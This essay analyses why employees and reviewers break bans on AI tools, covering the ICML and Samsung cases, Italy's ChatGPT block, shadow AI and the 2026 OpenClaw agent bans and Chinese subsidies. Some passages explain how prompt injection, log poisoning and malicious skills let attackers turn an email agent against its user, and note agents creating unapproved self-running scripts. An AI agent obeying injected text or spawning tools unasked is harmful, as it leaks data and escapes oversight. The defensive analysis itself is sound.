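Deterrence theory assumes that rule-breakers have weighed the risk. According to neutralization theory, most of them accept the rule and would feel guilty about breaking it unless they could find a reason it does not apply this time. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed the theory in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency. Typical excuses are that nobody gets hurt, that the person had no real choice, or that a record of good work has earned them some leeway.

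Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the theory to information security. They gave employees short scenarios in which someone breaks a security policy, asked how likely they would be to do the same, and measured both the excuses they accepted and the sanctions they expected. The excuses included denial of injury, for example that breaking the policy is acceptable "if no harm is done", and denial of responsibility, for example that it is acceptable if the employee does not understand the policy. Accepting such excuses strongly predicted the intention to break the rules. Expected formal sanctions had no significant effect once the statistical model included the excuses.

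The result is suggestive, but agreeing that it is fine to break a policy when no harm is done is close to saying that one would break it. The two answers may be correlated because both express the same relaxed attitude, in which case the excuse does not cause the intention. Surveying more people would not fix this problem. Siponen and Vance also measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical scenario, without the pressure of a real deadline.

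Later research has found slightly more support for sanctions. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019), a meta-analysis of 95 empirical papers on compliance with security policies, found that attitudes and personal ethics predicted compliance better than punishment did. A second meta-analysis from the same year, by Trang and Brendel, found that sanctions deter violations overall, but that the effect depends on the setting and is stronger when the violation is malicious. Most people who use unapproved AI mean no harm, and sanctions work less well against violations of that kind.

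*High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, a study of future auditors, points out that the sanctions in deterrence research are typically moderate, whereas an auditor who falsifies information can lose a career. ICML's penalty is harsher than a reprimand but milder than the end of a career, so it is a stronger test of deterrence than most of the research offers.

ICML reviewers attributed questionable AI use to too many papers, too little time, and uncertainty about what was allowed, which are much like the excuses in the theory. These answers came from reviewers under both policies, but uncertainty is a far more convincing reason under the permissive policy, which listed permitted and forbidden tasks, than under a total ban. Too much work can be an honest reason as well as an excuse, and people who explain themselves months later may not know which it was. Citing too much work also fits the idea of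 a compliance budget, the limited effort people will put into following rules before they start to ignore them.

Denial of injury would have had some basis in fact. The organizers randomly chose a tenth of the papers whose authors allowed AI and put them under the ban, and Kim and colleagues compared them with the rest. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the switched papers and 26.5 percent of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. This suggests that a reviewer who used AI under the ban would rarely have seen any damage from it. It does not show that AI use was harmless, since many reviewers ignored their policy and a score is weak evidence of a review's quality.

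### From reviewing to the workplace

The ICML ban mainly protected human judgment and authors' wishes, and secondarily the confidentiality of papers. Reviewers are unpaid, many review only because they have submitted a paper, and using language models is routine in their field. Violation rates at ICML are therefore a poor guide to those at a bank or a hospital, which can monitor its own network and dismiss employees, but whose employees can also use AI on their personal phones.

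Workplaces probably also miss many violations. If a company's monitoring software catches 50 people sending documents to a chatbot, its security team should not assume that only 50 did so. Consent to a policy has limits in workplaces too. New employees often sign an acceptable-use policy along with a dozen other forms, which is a much weaker commitment than choosing between two policies and confirming the choice on each review.

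Checks of this kind can also damage trust. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce a rule closer to a workplace security policy. Its reviewers could use chatbots for background research but could not upload the confidential papers. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had at first rejected a paper because he believed its authors had planted the text. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. Both may be right, since people who follow a rule can resent being watched and still be glad when others get caught.

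A third conference, ICLR, relies on disclosure. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited use of AI, but reviewers must report it and submit the assessment they wrote themselves. For its 2026 conference, ICLR also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. An employer could copy this by letting staff use AI openly and holding them responsible for the result. That would deal with bad work, which somebody can notice and correct, but it would do less to protect confidential data, because reporting that a customer file was sent to an outside chatbot doesn't reverse the leak.

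## Company bans on chatbots, from Samsung in 2023 onward

Samsung Electronics banned chatbots in the spring of 2023 because it could not take back what its engineers had already sent to one. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, reported that the company's chip division had found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive information to ChatGPT for work. According to the technology site TweakTown, one employee pasted in the source code of a confidential database to check it for errors, another asked for help optimizing code, and a third asked for minutes of an internal meeting based on a video of it. The engineers did not defy the ban, since they uploaded the material before it was imposed, but they may well have broken older rules about confidential material.

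Samsung announced the ban on the last Friday of April to its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023). Samsung worried that data sent to a chatbot is stored on outside servers, is hard to retrieve or delete, and might reach other users, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo (The Japan Times, 2023). The worry was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI told users that it trained its models on what they submitted and warned them not to upload anything confidential (Fortune, 2023).

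The ban covered Samsung-owned computers, tablets and phones, as well as the company's internal networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*. Samsung could not block access on an employee's own phone over a mobile connection, so there it had to rely on its warning that misuse could lead to "termination", which Gordon (2023) quoted from the memo in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. In a survey Samsung ran in April, 65 percent of respondents thought such AI tools posed a security risk.

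Samsung said the ban would last only until it had a secure way to use these tools. The DX division officially allowed outside chatbots about three years later. Until then, the company steered employees toward Gauss, its own AI platform. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that DX employees could use all three services from June 12, 2026. Samsung had first tested them with 2,500 employees and asked which they preferred, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. The chip division still had no date for access. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced ChatGPT and Codex, a coding agent, for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea. That appears to include the chip division,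 where the trouble began.

This was only a partial reversal, because the version Samsung bought comes with data protection and access controls that an engineer pasting code into a consumer account in 2023 did not have. But pressure from the top had also grown, as Samsung's executive chairman had recently called for faster adoption of AI and more use of outside services. Samsung had already supplied an approved tool, Gauss, as security advisers usually recommend. It kept Gauss, which connects to its internal systems, but evidently decided that Gauss alone was not enough.

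Other large employers reacted similarly to ChatGPT. Fortune reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had banned it for their staff, and Amazon warned employees in January 2023 against uploading information to such services. The risk is more serious for banks than for Samsung, since much of what their employees could leak belongs to customers.

### The compliance budget

An employee who obeys a chatbot ban has to keep doing by hand, every day, what a chatbot could do in a minute. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, studied how much of this kind of burden people will accept. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended on the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people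 put up with a certain amount of trouble for the sake of security, and that compliance declines beyond that point.

In her lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists what uses up the budget: physical effort, mental effort and any interference with the employee's real work, such as a task that fails, has to wait or must start over. Her examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and creating four passwords a year for systems that people open once or twice. The burden people perceive matters more than the burden one could measure, and the burdens of separate rules add up.

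An employee may therefore break a chatbot ban because password rules, encrypted drives and training videos have already used up much of their patience, and the ban happens to be the rule in their way. On this theory, a company could improve compliance with the ban by dropping an unrelated rule that does little good.

The budget is a metaphor, and it can't be quantified from 17 interviews. The only way to tell how much of it a person has left is to watch whether they comply, so it is easy to explain any violation afterwards by saying the budget had run out. A fair test would be to make one rule less burdensome and check whether people then follow a different one better.

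A larger study at least shows that people break rules while aware of the danger. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. Half of the employees had shared passwords so that colleagues could get into a system quickly, and 53 percent had moved sensitive data on their own unencrypted memory sticks. One survey question described a group with a deadline, a large set of restricted files, and some members who lacked permission to open them. Getting permission would take about a week. The most popular answer, from about a third of respondents, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list, and the same people rated this a serious breach, 4 out of 5. In their comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from a breach as merely possible.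 (All four answers on offer broke the rules, so the survey can't show how many people would have waited the week.)

Threats like Samsung's are also hard to carry out. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that publicly threatens instant dismissal for any breach of its main security rules, but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month to enforce this. Once employees notice that the dismissals do not happen, the chance of punishment, which deterrence depends on, falls to almost nothing, however severe the stated penalty.

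### Who gains the minutes and who bears the loss

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, proposed that advice does more good than harm only if

Δ*cost* < Δ*p* × *H*

where Δ*cost* is the effort of following the advice, Δ*p* is how much it lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and costs each victim ten hours. The average user then loses six minutes a year, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth about one second of effort a day. Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. For someone on the minimum wage, that pays for 2.6 minutes of vigilance annually. Banks refunded most of these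 losses anyway, which left the customers even less to gain.

Herley's argument only partly applies to chatbots at work. In his examples, following the advice burdens the public as a whole more than the attacks harm it. A company's rule may prevent enough harm to be justified, but most of that harm would fall on the employer rather than the employee who has to follow it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot saves an employee 15 minutes a day. Over 220 working days that is 55 hours, worth $2,200 at $40 an hour. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 employees who use it this way causes a serious leak each year. The employer loses $5 million, about the average cost of a breach in IBM's latest study, and the employee loses a job, which we can value at $50,000. The expected yearly loss per employee is then $5,000 for the employer and $50 for the employee.

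If a chatbot saves $2,200 worth of time but poses a $50 risk to the employee and a $5,000 risk to the employer, the employee will use it and the employer will ban it, even if all the saved time goes into more work for the company. Neither is making a mistake, and a training course on the dangers would not change the employee's figures.

Whether a ban saves the employer money depends heavily on the chance of a leak. If it is one in 10,000, the employer's expected loss falls to $500, and the ban wastes $1,700 per employee per year. The ban breaks even at roughly one in 2,300. No company knows its true figure, and IBM's study can't be used to estimate it because it covers only organizations that were breached. The $5 million is probably also too high for a typical case, because most pasted paragraphs never cause a breach. So two similar firms can make opposite decisions about chatbots without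 either being careless.

### Shadow security

Most employees seem to care what happens to the company, although the example assumes they don't. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed 118 interviews at a large multinational. The interviews apparently came from the same round as those in the energy company study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. All 118 employees understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. When they thought they could not follow the official rule, many replaced it with a precaution of their own, which the researchers call shadow security.

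Thirty-seven of the employees wrote down passwords they could not remember but took some care with the paper. One employee had no encrypted memory stick, so they copied files onto an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. The employee admitted that this "isn't perfect but it's quicker", and anyone who found the stick could probably have recovered the files. A chatbot user might likewise remove the client's name before pasting in a contract. This is better than nothing, but the remaining details may still identify the client.

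Managers were usually involved in these workarounds. Fifty-seven of the employees said they interpreted security rules by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had no security training. Managers are responsible for the team's output and tend to accept workarounds that protect it. The same seems to happen with AI. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports on a survey by the news site Cybernews of more than 1,000 US employees, 59 percent of whom used AI tools their companies had not formally approved. Most of these users said their direct managers knew about this and supported it. Among executives and senior managers, 93 percent used such tools themselves.

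The 118 participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they probably cared more about security than their colleagues did. The practical suggestion still holds up well, because security teams can learn from a workaround which rule does not fit the work, and employees will often explain the problem if they trust the person asking. The head of security promised participants that nobody would be identified or followed up. Eight of them said they had reported security problems before and felt that nobody had listened.

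### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI had responded. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to measure the effects of suddenly losing access to the tool. They published two versions of the study, with quite different results.

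Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in Italians' activity after Italy blocked ChatGPT with changes over the same days in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a finished version of software fell by about half on the first two working days, and then recovered. About 24 in 1,000 of these users would have published one on a given day without the block, and about 12 did. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, nor did the activity of users who listed no affiliation.

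*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced an earlier version that had estimated a 50 percent drop in output from Italy's ChatGPT ban. With more than 36,000 users, Spain as an additional comparison country and broader measures of output, the economists found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes, but the gain shrank within days. The economists suspect that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, though it may also have distracted them.

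Both versions include the evidence of evasion. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, use of a hard-to-block entry route to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. People evidently started looking for a way around the block almost at once, but the data do not show how many found one or gave up.

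A company ban differs from Italy's in ways that could make evasion more or less likely. Italians could legally switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, whereas Samsung's ban covered the whole category. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so evasion at work is more likely to happen on a personal phone. The disruption a ban causes has probably changed most. ChatGPT in April 2023 was a few months old and made many programming mistakes. Losing the coding tools of 2026 for a month would hurt a software team far more and give its members more reason to evade the ban.

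### Does an approved tool solve the problem?

The standard advice is to give staff a safe tool instead of banning chatbots. In guidance dated September 7, 2026, the NCSC recommended finding out why employees use unapproved AI and offering them secure alternatives, ITPro reported. Where policies do not meet business needs, the agency expects staff to keep adopting new services faster than their employers can assess them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, told organizations that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want and set clear limits on their use.

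Chismon is right that a company cannot block every tool, but it can block the most popular ones, and some employees will not bother to look further. Those who do may end up with an obscure service that is worse than the blocked one. Canale and Soulis cite a model of how organizations govern AI tools that employees bring to work, in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline policy. Such a model depends on its assumptions about how many people obey, and that number is in dispute. When Canale and Soulis's own detector finds an agent on an employee's computer, instead of blocking the program it shows a notice that the employee has to acknowledge.

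Approved tools often fall short of employees' needs. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 percent said the tools fully met their needs. Journal of Accountancy does not make clear whether the 33 percent is a share of all employees or only of those with an approved tool. If it is a share of all employees, nearly two-thirds of those with an approved tool are fully satisfied; otherwise, only a third are. Either way, many people with approved tools have a reason to look elsewhere.

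In the invented example above, suppose the company supplies a chatbot that saves 12 minutes a day instead of 15. The unapproved one now saves only three extra minutes, worth $440 a year, so the employee's incentive to use it has fallen by 80 percent. But $440 is still far more than the employee's $50 risk. To remove the incentive completely, the approved tool's daily time savings would have to stay within about 20 seconds of those of the best tool on the market, which few IT departments can promise while new models keep coming out. Real people are less calculating than this, and many will use whatever is already on their screen.

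It is still unclear how much an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones. The surveys collected answers from each person only once, so they cannot show whether people changed their habits after their employer bought a chatbot. Employees who have an approved tool also tend to work at companies where everyone uses more AI. The Australian operators reported that staff kept using public tools after Copilot arrived, but they based this on impressions, not counts.

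A company could easily test whether an approved tool reduces the use of outside chatbots. It would count visits to those chatbots from its network for a few months, give the approved tool to randomly chosen departments, and compare them with the rest. Samsung's trial with 2,500 employees would have been a good opportunity to do this. The test would miss chatbot use on personal phones, where employees might ask their most awkward questions even if they used the approved tool for routine work.

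Supplying an approved tool is probably worthwhile even if it replaces little unapproved use, because a contract covers each document that goes through it and each one leaves a record.

### What bans are good for

Chatbot bans have a worse reputation than they deserve, partly because successful bans don't make the news. The best evidence on whether people obey them comes from ICML, which randomly assigned its reviewers. The ban there clearly reduced AI use, although many reviewers broke it. A ban may therefore work for a company that wants to reduce AI use and can tolerate some violations.

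A ban also settles who is responsible. Before Samsung's memo, an engineer could say that nobody had ruled out ChatGPT. Afterwards, the company could discipline anyone who used it and show customers and courts that it had tried to protect its secrets. In most countries, the law protects a trade secret only if the firm took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court may give little weight to a ban that managers themselves broke every day, though cynics will argue that a ban can serve its legal purpose even if everybody ignores it.

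Delay also has some value. In the spring of 2023, companies had little experience with chatbots, and OpenAI was training on what users typed. Samsung could wait, build something of its own, and buy access later on better terms. Its loss in the meantime depends on how much the tools would have helped its engineers, and the Italian study suggests that they would not have helped much in 2023. A company that started a three-year ban today would lose far more.

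The case for a ban is strongest where a single leak would do serious, irreversible harm, as with unreleased chip designs, patient records or the details of a merger. The expected harm can then outweigh any time the chatbot would plausibly save, and the rule is short enough to remember. A narrow ban also helps the security team because, as Kirlappos and colleagues point out, common rule-breaking creates noise that hides the signs of a real attack. The team can investigate every alert if the company forbids only the upload of chip designs, whereas an alert about a forbidden chatbot visit is useless when half the staff make such visits every day.

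## OpenClaw in 2026: banned at work, installed anyway, subsidized by cities

In early 2026, several large technology companies banned OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. An agent can leak anything it can open, whereas the chatbots Samsung banned could leak only what employees gave them. OpenClaw had been on GitHub only since November 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, so the bans came about three months after its release, compared with about five months for Samsung's ban on ChatGPT.

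OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and carries out tasks step by step under the direction of a language model. Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that it can read email, manage a calendar, organize files and control the mouse and keyboard. A post from Cisco (2026) adds that it can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and install its own tools. Unless the language model also runs on the user's computer, OpenClaw sends text from the user's messages and files to the company that supplies the model at each step.

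By the time Cisco published the post, OpenClaw had 180,000 stars on GitHub, and OpenAI had hired Steinberger. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the number measures interest, not installations. Volunteers were still managing the project when *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described its choice between remaining an experimental hacker project and becoming a tool companies could rely on. The nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation now oversees it.

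### Why security teams objected

OpenClaw's supporters do not dispute that it is risky. Its documentation describes an assistant that holds the user's credentials, reads mail and runs commands. It also warns that agents "deserve more scrutiny than anything you have installed before". Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were concerned about how few limits OpenClaw had. Ben Seri, cofounder of Zafran Security, said, "The only rule is that it has no rules." Users can customize it as they like, which is also much of its appeal. The dangers Fortune lists include leaked data, unintended commands, and attackers taking over the agent through malware or prompt injection.

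To steal a contract by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads text from strangers, can open the contract, and can send its contents out by messaging someone or visiting a website. If any of these is missing, the theft fails. An assistant that manages someone's email does all three as part of its job.

OpenClaw also had more ordinary flaws. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated, mentions an authentication bypass, which lets an attacker in without the proper login, and log poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a program's records that an agent may later read. It also reports stolen credentials, malware infections and malicious "skills" (add-ons that give the agent new abilities).

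The project's security guidance treats a default installation as high risk. It recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the system, limiting it to a short list of tools, switching off web browsing unless a task needs it, and keeping passwords out of instructions. Many users went further and ran OpenClaw on a spare computer, often a Mac mini.

Running OpenClaw on a spare computer protects the files on the main one but does little to protect accounts. An agent that can log in to the company's email can read it from any machine. The safest setup is a separate computer with no work accounts, but an agent there can't do much work. An employee who strictly follows the advice therefore gives up most of what made OpenClaw attractive, and a better security guide wouldn't change that.

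### The company bans

On February 9, 2026, Seo reported that Naver (a South Korean search company), Kakao (a messaging company) and Danggeun (a second-hand marketplace) had recently restricted OpenClaw and notified their employees, including developers. These were the first formal bans on a specific AI tool by Korean companies since the restrictions on DeepSeek a year earlier.

Kakao said that it had restricted OpenClaw "on our internal network and work devices" to protect the company's information. That rule would cover most of the risk from a chatbot, because an employee at home would first have to copy the material out, but it covers less of the risk from an agent. An employee could install OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to a work email account without using a work device or joining the internal network. To prevent this, a company has to control which machines and programs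 can log in to its accounts. Many companies have such controls, but restricting one product does not put them in place.

The OECD's summary also lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior. According to Cisco, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had tested it himself. Testing an agent on a private computer with no company accounts exposes none of the company's data, so his doing so need not be hypocritical. Still, employees who hear that the boss has tried a tool may give less weight to a memo against it.

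Naver was willing to use other agents. It later gave Claude Code, a coding agent, to its entire engineering organization of thousands of people, according to Anthropic, which supplies it. Like OpenClaw, Claude Code runs commands on a user's computer with the user's permissions and is vulnerable to prompt injection. But Naver chose Claude Code, knows which engineers have it, and has a supplier to call when something goes wrong. Like Samsung, Naver first imposed a ban and later approved a tool. Claude Code probably did not satisfy everyone who had wanted OpenClaw, because a coding agent is a poor replacement for an assistant that answers email and books flights.

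### How much staff use is documented

The bans are easier to document than violations of them. In the week of the Korean bans, Asia Business Daily reported that use of OpenClaw was increasing while more IT companies prohibited it. Students, freelancers and employees of other companies could account for all of the increase. Seo does not say how many Naver or Kakao employees used OpenClaw before or after the notice. Some employees very likely kept using it, given how reviewers and office workers behaved under other AI bans, but nobody has shown how many.

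The clearest evidence of use by staff comes from Cisco, which welcomed it. Thimaya Subaiya, its executive vice president of operations, invited early adopters from across the company, along with the senior vice president of IT, to share their experiences of OpenClaw openly. The early adopters had evidently begun using it before the invitation. Inviting them to talk about it is close to what the research on shadow security recommends. A meeting like this will mostly attract enthusiasts, though, because someone whose agent had sent a customer's file to the wrong address would have little reason to attend.

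Security vendors publish much larger numbers, but these cover AI tools of all kinds. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* cites research for ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, in which 74 percent of organizations were running more AI tools than they had expected. Among those that had predicted five or fewer, 30 percent had at least 16. The article uses these figures to introduce the danger of agents, but a translation website or a grammar checker would count the same as OpenClaw. The figures show that managers had lost track of the tools, but not that anyone had forbidden them.

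Canale and Soulis cite another vendor, which examined nearly 10,000 developers' computers and found that about half of the developers had at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to tools. This finding is closer to the subject because these servers extend what an agent can do, and the vendor found some that were missing from the company's central inventory. But the sample includes only developers, who adopt these tools earliest, and a manager may still have approved a server that was missing from the inventory.

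Massive, which sells access to a large network of home internet connections, advertises a "swarm of 145,000 OpenClaw agents". Its product, ClawPod, sends an agent's web requests through home connections in more than 195 countries so that websites are less likely to block them. According to the same advertisement, members cannot yet contribute their own connections, and the traffic travels over Massive's existing network. The 145,000 agents may exist, but the figure does not measure how many are used in offices.

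### Warnings and subsidies in China

China's industry ministry warned about insecure OpenClaw installations in February 2026 but did not ban the tool, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. The ministry urged organizations to check how exposed their installations were and to require strong authentication.

On March 7, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed paying companies to adopt OpenClaw. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) reported that the Wuxi High-Tech Zone, in Jiangsu province, followed on March 9. Both proposals were drafts for public comment, and both linked OpenClaw to "one-person companies", in which a single founder relies on AI for work that would otherwise need employees. The table combines the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) with Cang's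 account of Wuxi's plan in *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (2026). Five million yuan was worth about $726,000.

| Purpose | Longgang draft | Wuxi draft |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or building OpenClaw systems | Up to 40% of the cost, at most 2 million yuan a year per company | Not reported |
| Writing software for it | Up to 2 million yuan for important code, skills or uses with robots | Up to 1 million yuan for leading work on open-source frameworks or standards |
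| Large projects | Up to 50% of the cost, at most 4 million yuan | Up to 5 million yuan, for example for robots or automated inspection |
| Investment in start-ups | Up to 10 million yuan for a stake in the company | Not reported |
| Offices for one-person companies | Up to 18 months at a reduced rate | Up to three years rent-free |
| Support for individuals | Up to 100,000 yuan for graduates who settle in the district | Up to 120,000 yuan for living costs of first-time founders |

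Under Longgang's plan, a company that spent 1 million yuan on an OpenClaw "digital employee" could get 400,000 yuan back, and one that spent 5 million would reach the subsidy cap. The district also proposed "lobster service zones", named after the program's logo, where people could have OpenClaw installed for free. Tencent held a free setup session in Shenzhen around the same time.

The Longgang draft does not mention security. Longgang would remove personal details from the public data it opens to developers and limit some payments to applicants who meet unstated conditions. But a company could apparently claim its 40 percent without isolating the agent or taking any of the other precautions the ministry had urged a month earlier. Wuxi's twelve policies did cover compliance, although Cang does not say what that part required.

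Other districts soon followed. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) reported that on March 10 Longhua, also in Shenzhen, offered up to 20 million yuan for key agent projects. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reported that six districts in different cities published OpenClaw subsidy plans within one week, and that the plans looked nearly identical.

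Futian, another Shenzhen district, used a version of OpenClaw in its own administration. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reported that the system checks seven types of documents for people changing a health permit. Applicants used to wait up to a working day for an official to do this first check, and the system now gives the official an opinion within minutes. It also sorts public complaints, a job that could take employees a month.

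These figures come from people with a stake in the project, including Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company Futian commissioned to develop the system. Xiao said it runs on the government's external network, behind the existing cloud security. That is more protection than an employee's laptop would offer. But the documents come from members of the public, so an attacker could submit one containing a prompt injection. The official who reads the opinion is therefore an important safeguard, as long as they don't just skim it to save time.

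The national warnings continued after the subsidy plans came out. Later in March, the national cyber emergency team and an industry association advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer closed off from the rest of the system). Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) describes separate advice for each of these three groups. A national standards committee then consulted on guidelines for such agents from March 31 to April 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). Two days after the consultation closed, the emergency team published another advisory.

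It is unclear whether Longgang or Wuxi ever adopted its plan. Longgang's draft set a three-year term but left the start date blank. The closest follow-up came at the end of July, when Wuxi's province published *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026). "OPC" stands for one-person company, and the title no longer mentions OpenClaw. Supporting a kind of business is safer for a government than supporting one program, which may lose popularity or be named in the next security advisory. Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, has also offered one-person companies up to three months' free use of an AI platform that includes OpenClaw, according to the undated *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*.

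### One government judged on safety, another on growth

The contrast makes sense if different levels of government are responsible for different things. The emergency team's job is to prevent and handle incidents, and it gets no credit for a successful start-up in Longgang. A district government is responsible for companies, jobs and tax revenue. Economists have long described Chinese local officials as competing for promotion, with growth helping them win it, although they disagree about how much growth counts.

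The benefits and the damage also fall in different places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an OpenClaw program brings a district 100 million yuan a year in new business, while the resulting leaks and break-ins cost people across China 150 million. If 2 percent of the damage falls inside the district, the district comes out 97 million ahead while the country loses 50 million. The district is much like the employee with the chatbot, who saved time while the employer bore nearly all of the risk.

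Competition between districts adds to the pressure. A founder who needs only a laptop and a desk can move to Wuxi as easily as to Longgang, so a district that waits for national security rules may lose that founder to one that doesn't. The invented example understates the problem if most of the 100 million yuan comes from businesses that would otherwise have opened in a neighboring district, because the country then gains far less from the program than the district does.

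The ministry had warned about OpenClaw without forbidding it, so none of this required officials to break a rule. Companies often divide responsibilities in a similar way. The security department writes the warning because it answers for breaches, the sales department buys the tool because it answers for revenue, and both do what their superiors reward. Repeating the warning to the sales department will not help much if its targets stay the same.

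### Was it a planned experiment?

China's central government has long let local governments try out policies before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. On this reading, the center set limits, the districts explored what was possible within them, and the drafts were meant to test reactions, so the districts and the ministry were never in conflict. Cheng describes the pattern as "Local sprint, central boundary".

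Several facts support this reading. The national guidance explained how to run OpenClaw more safely, which suggests the aim was not to get rid of it. Longgang's draft opens by citing a Shenzhen city government plan and "AI Plus", a national campaign to spread AI through the economy, so the district could fairly claim to be following instructions from above. Responsibilities for growth and security also overlap between levels of government. The industry ministry is supposed to promote the industries it regulates, and its provincial counterpart was one of the three departments that issued Jiangsu's measures in July. Cheng also notes that Beijing and Shanghai had offered no subsidies specific to OpenClaw, although Caixin reported that Shanghai held a competition for developers.

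The districts' behavior looks less like an experiment. To learn from a trial, a government would want districts to try different approaches, such as subsidies with strict security conditions in one place and without them in another, and compare the results. Six similar plans in one week would teach it little, and that speed suggests the districts were afraid of missing out. Longgang's draft also does not provide for counting security incidents among the companies it would pay, and without a count nobody could judge afterward whether the subsidy had been worth the risk.

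The two explanations can both be partly true. The central government probably tolerated the rush, since it could have stopped it with a single order, and tolerating it lets the government take credit for a success or blame the districts for a failure. But that doesn't mean it planned the rush as an experiment. The best evidence for a plan would be a final subsidy program that required the emergency team's precautions.

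### When agents make more tools

Subsidies and bans mainly change how many people start using an agent. Canale and Soulis's growth model also covers the software that agents leave behind. If an employee asks an agent for a weekly sales report, the agent may write a script and schedule it to run every Monday, and the employee may not know the script exists. If the script calls a language model to decide what to do next, it is another agent.

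The model follows the number of such unapproved items from month to month:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) × *X*ₜ + ρ × *A*ₜ

*X*ₜ is the number of unapproved scripts, automations and connections in month *t*, and *A*ₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees adds ρ new items a month through the agent. Each month, the organization removes or people abandon a share δ of the existing items. A share φ of the items are themselves agents, each of which creates σ more items a month without anyone asking.

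The total grows exponentially if σφ, the rate at which items reproduce, is larger than δ, the rate at which they disappear. It levels off if σφ is smaller than δ. A messaging app that someone installs without permission does not install other apps, so ordinary shadow IT has no σφ and always levels off in the model.

With the values Canale and Soulis chose to illustrate the model, a company's 1,000 employees, all using an unapproved agent, each add half an item a month, or 500 in total. σφ is 0.10, which could mean that a fifth of the items are agents that each create one new item every two months. If the company starts the month with 10,000 items, those items create another 1,000 and the employees add 500. If 5 percent of the old items disappear, the company loses 500 and ends the month with 11,000. If 15 percent disappear, it loses 1,500 and stays at 10,000.

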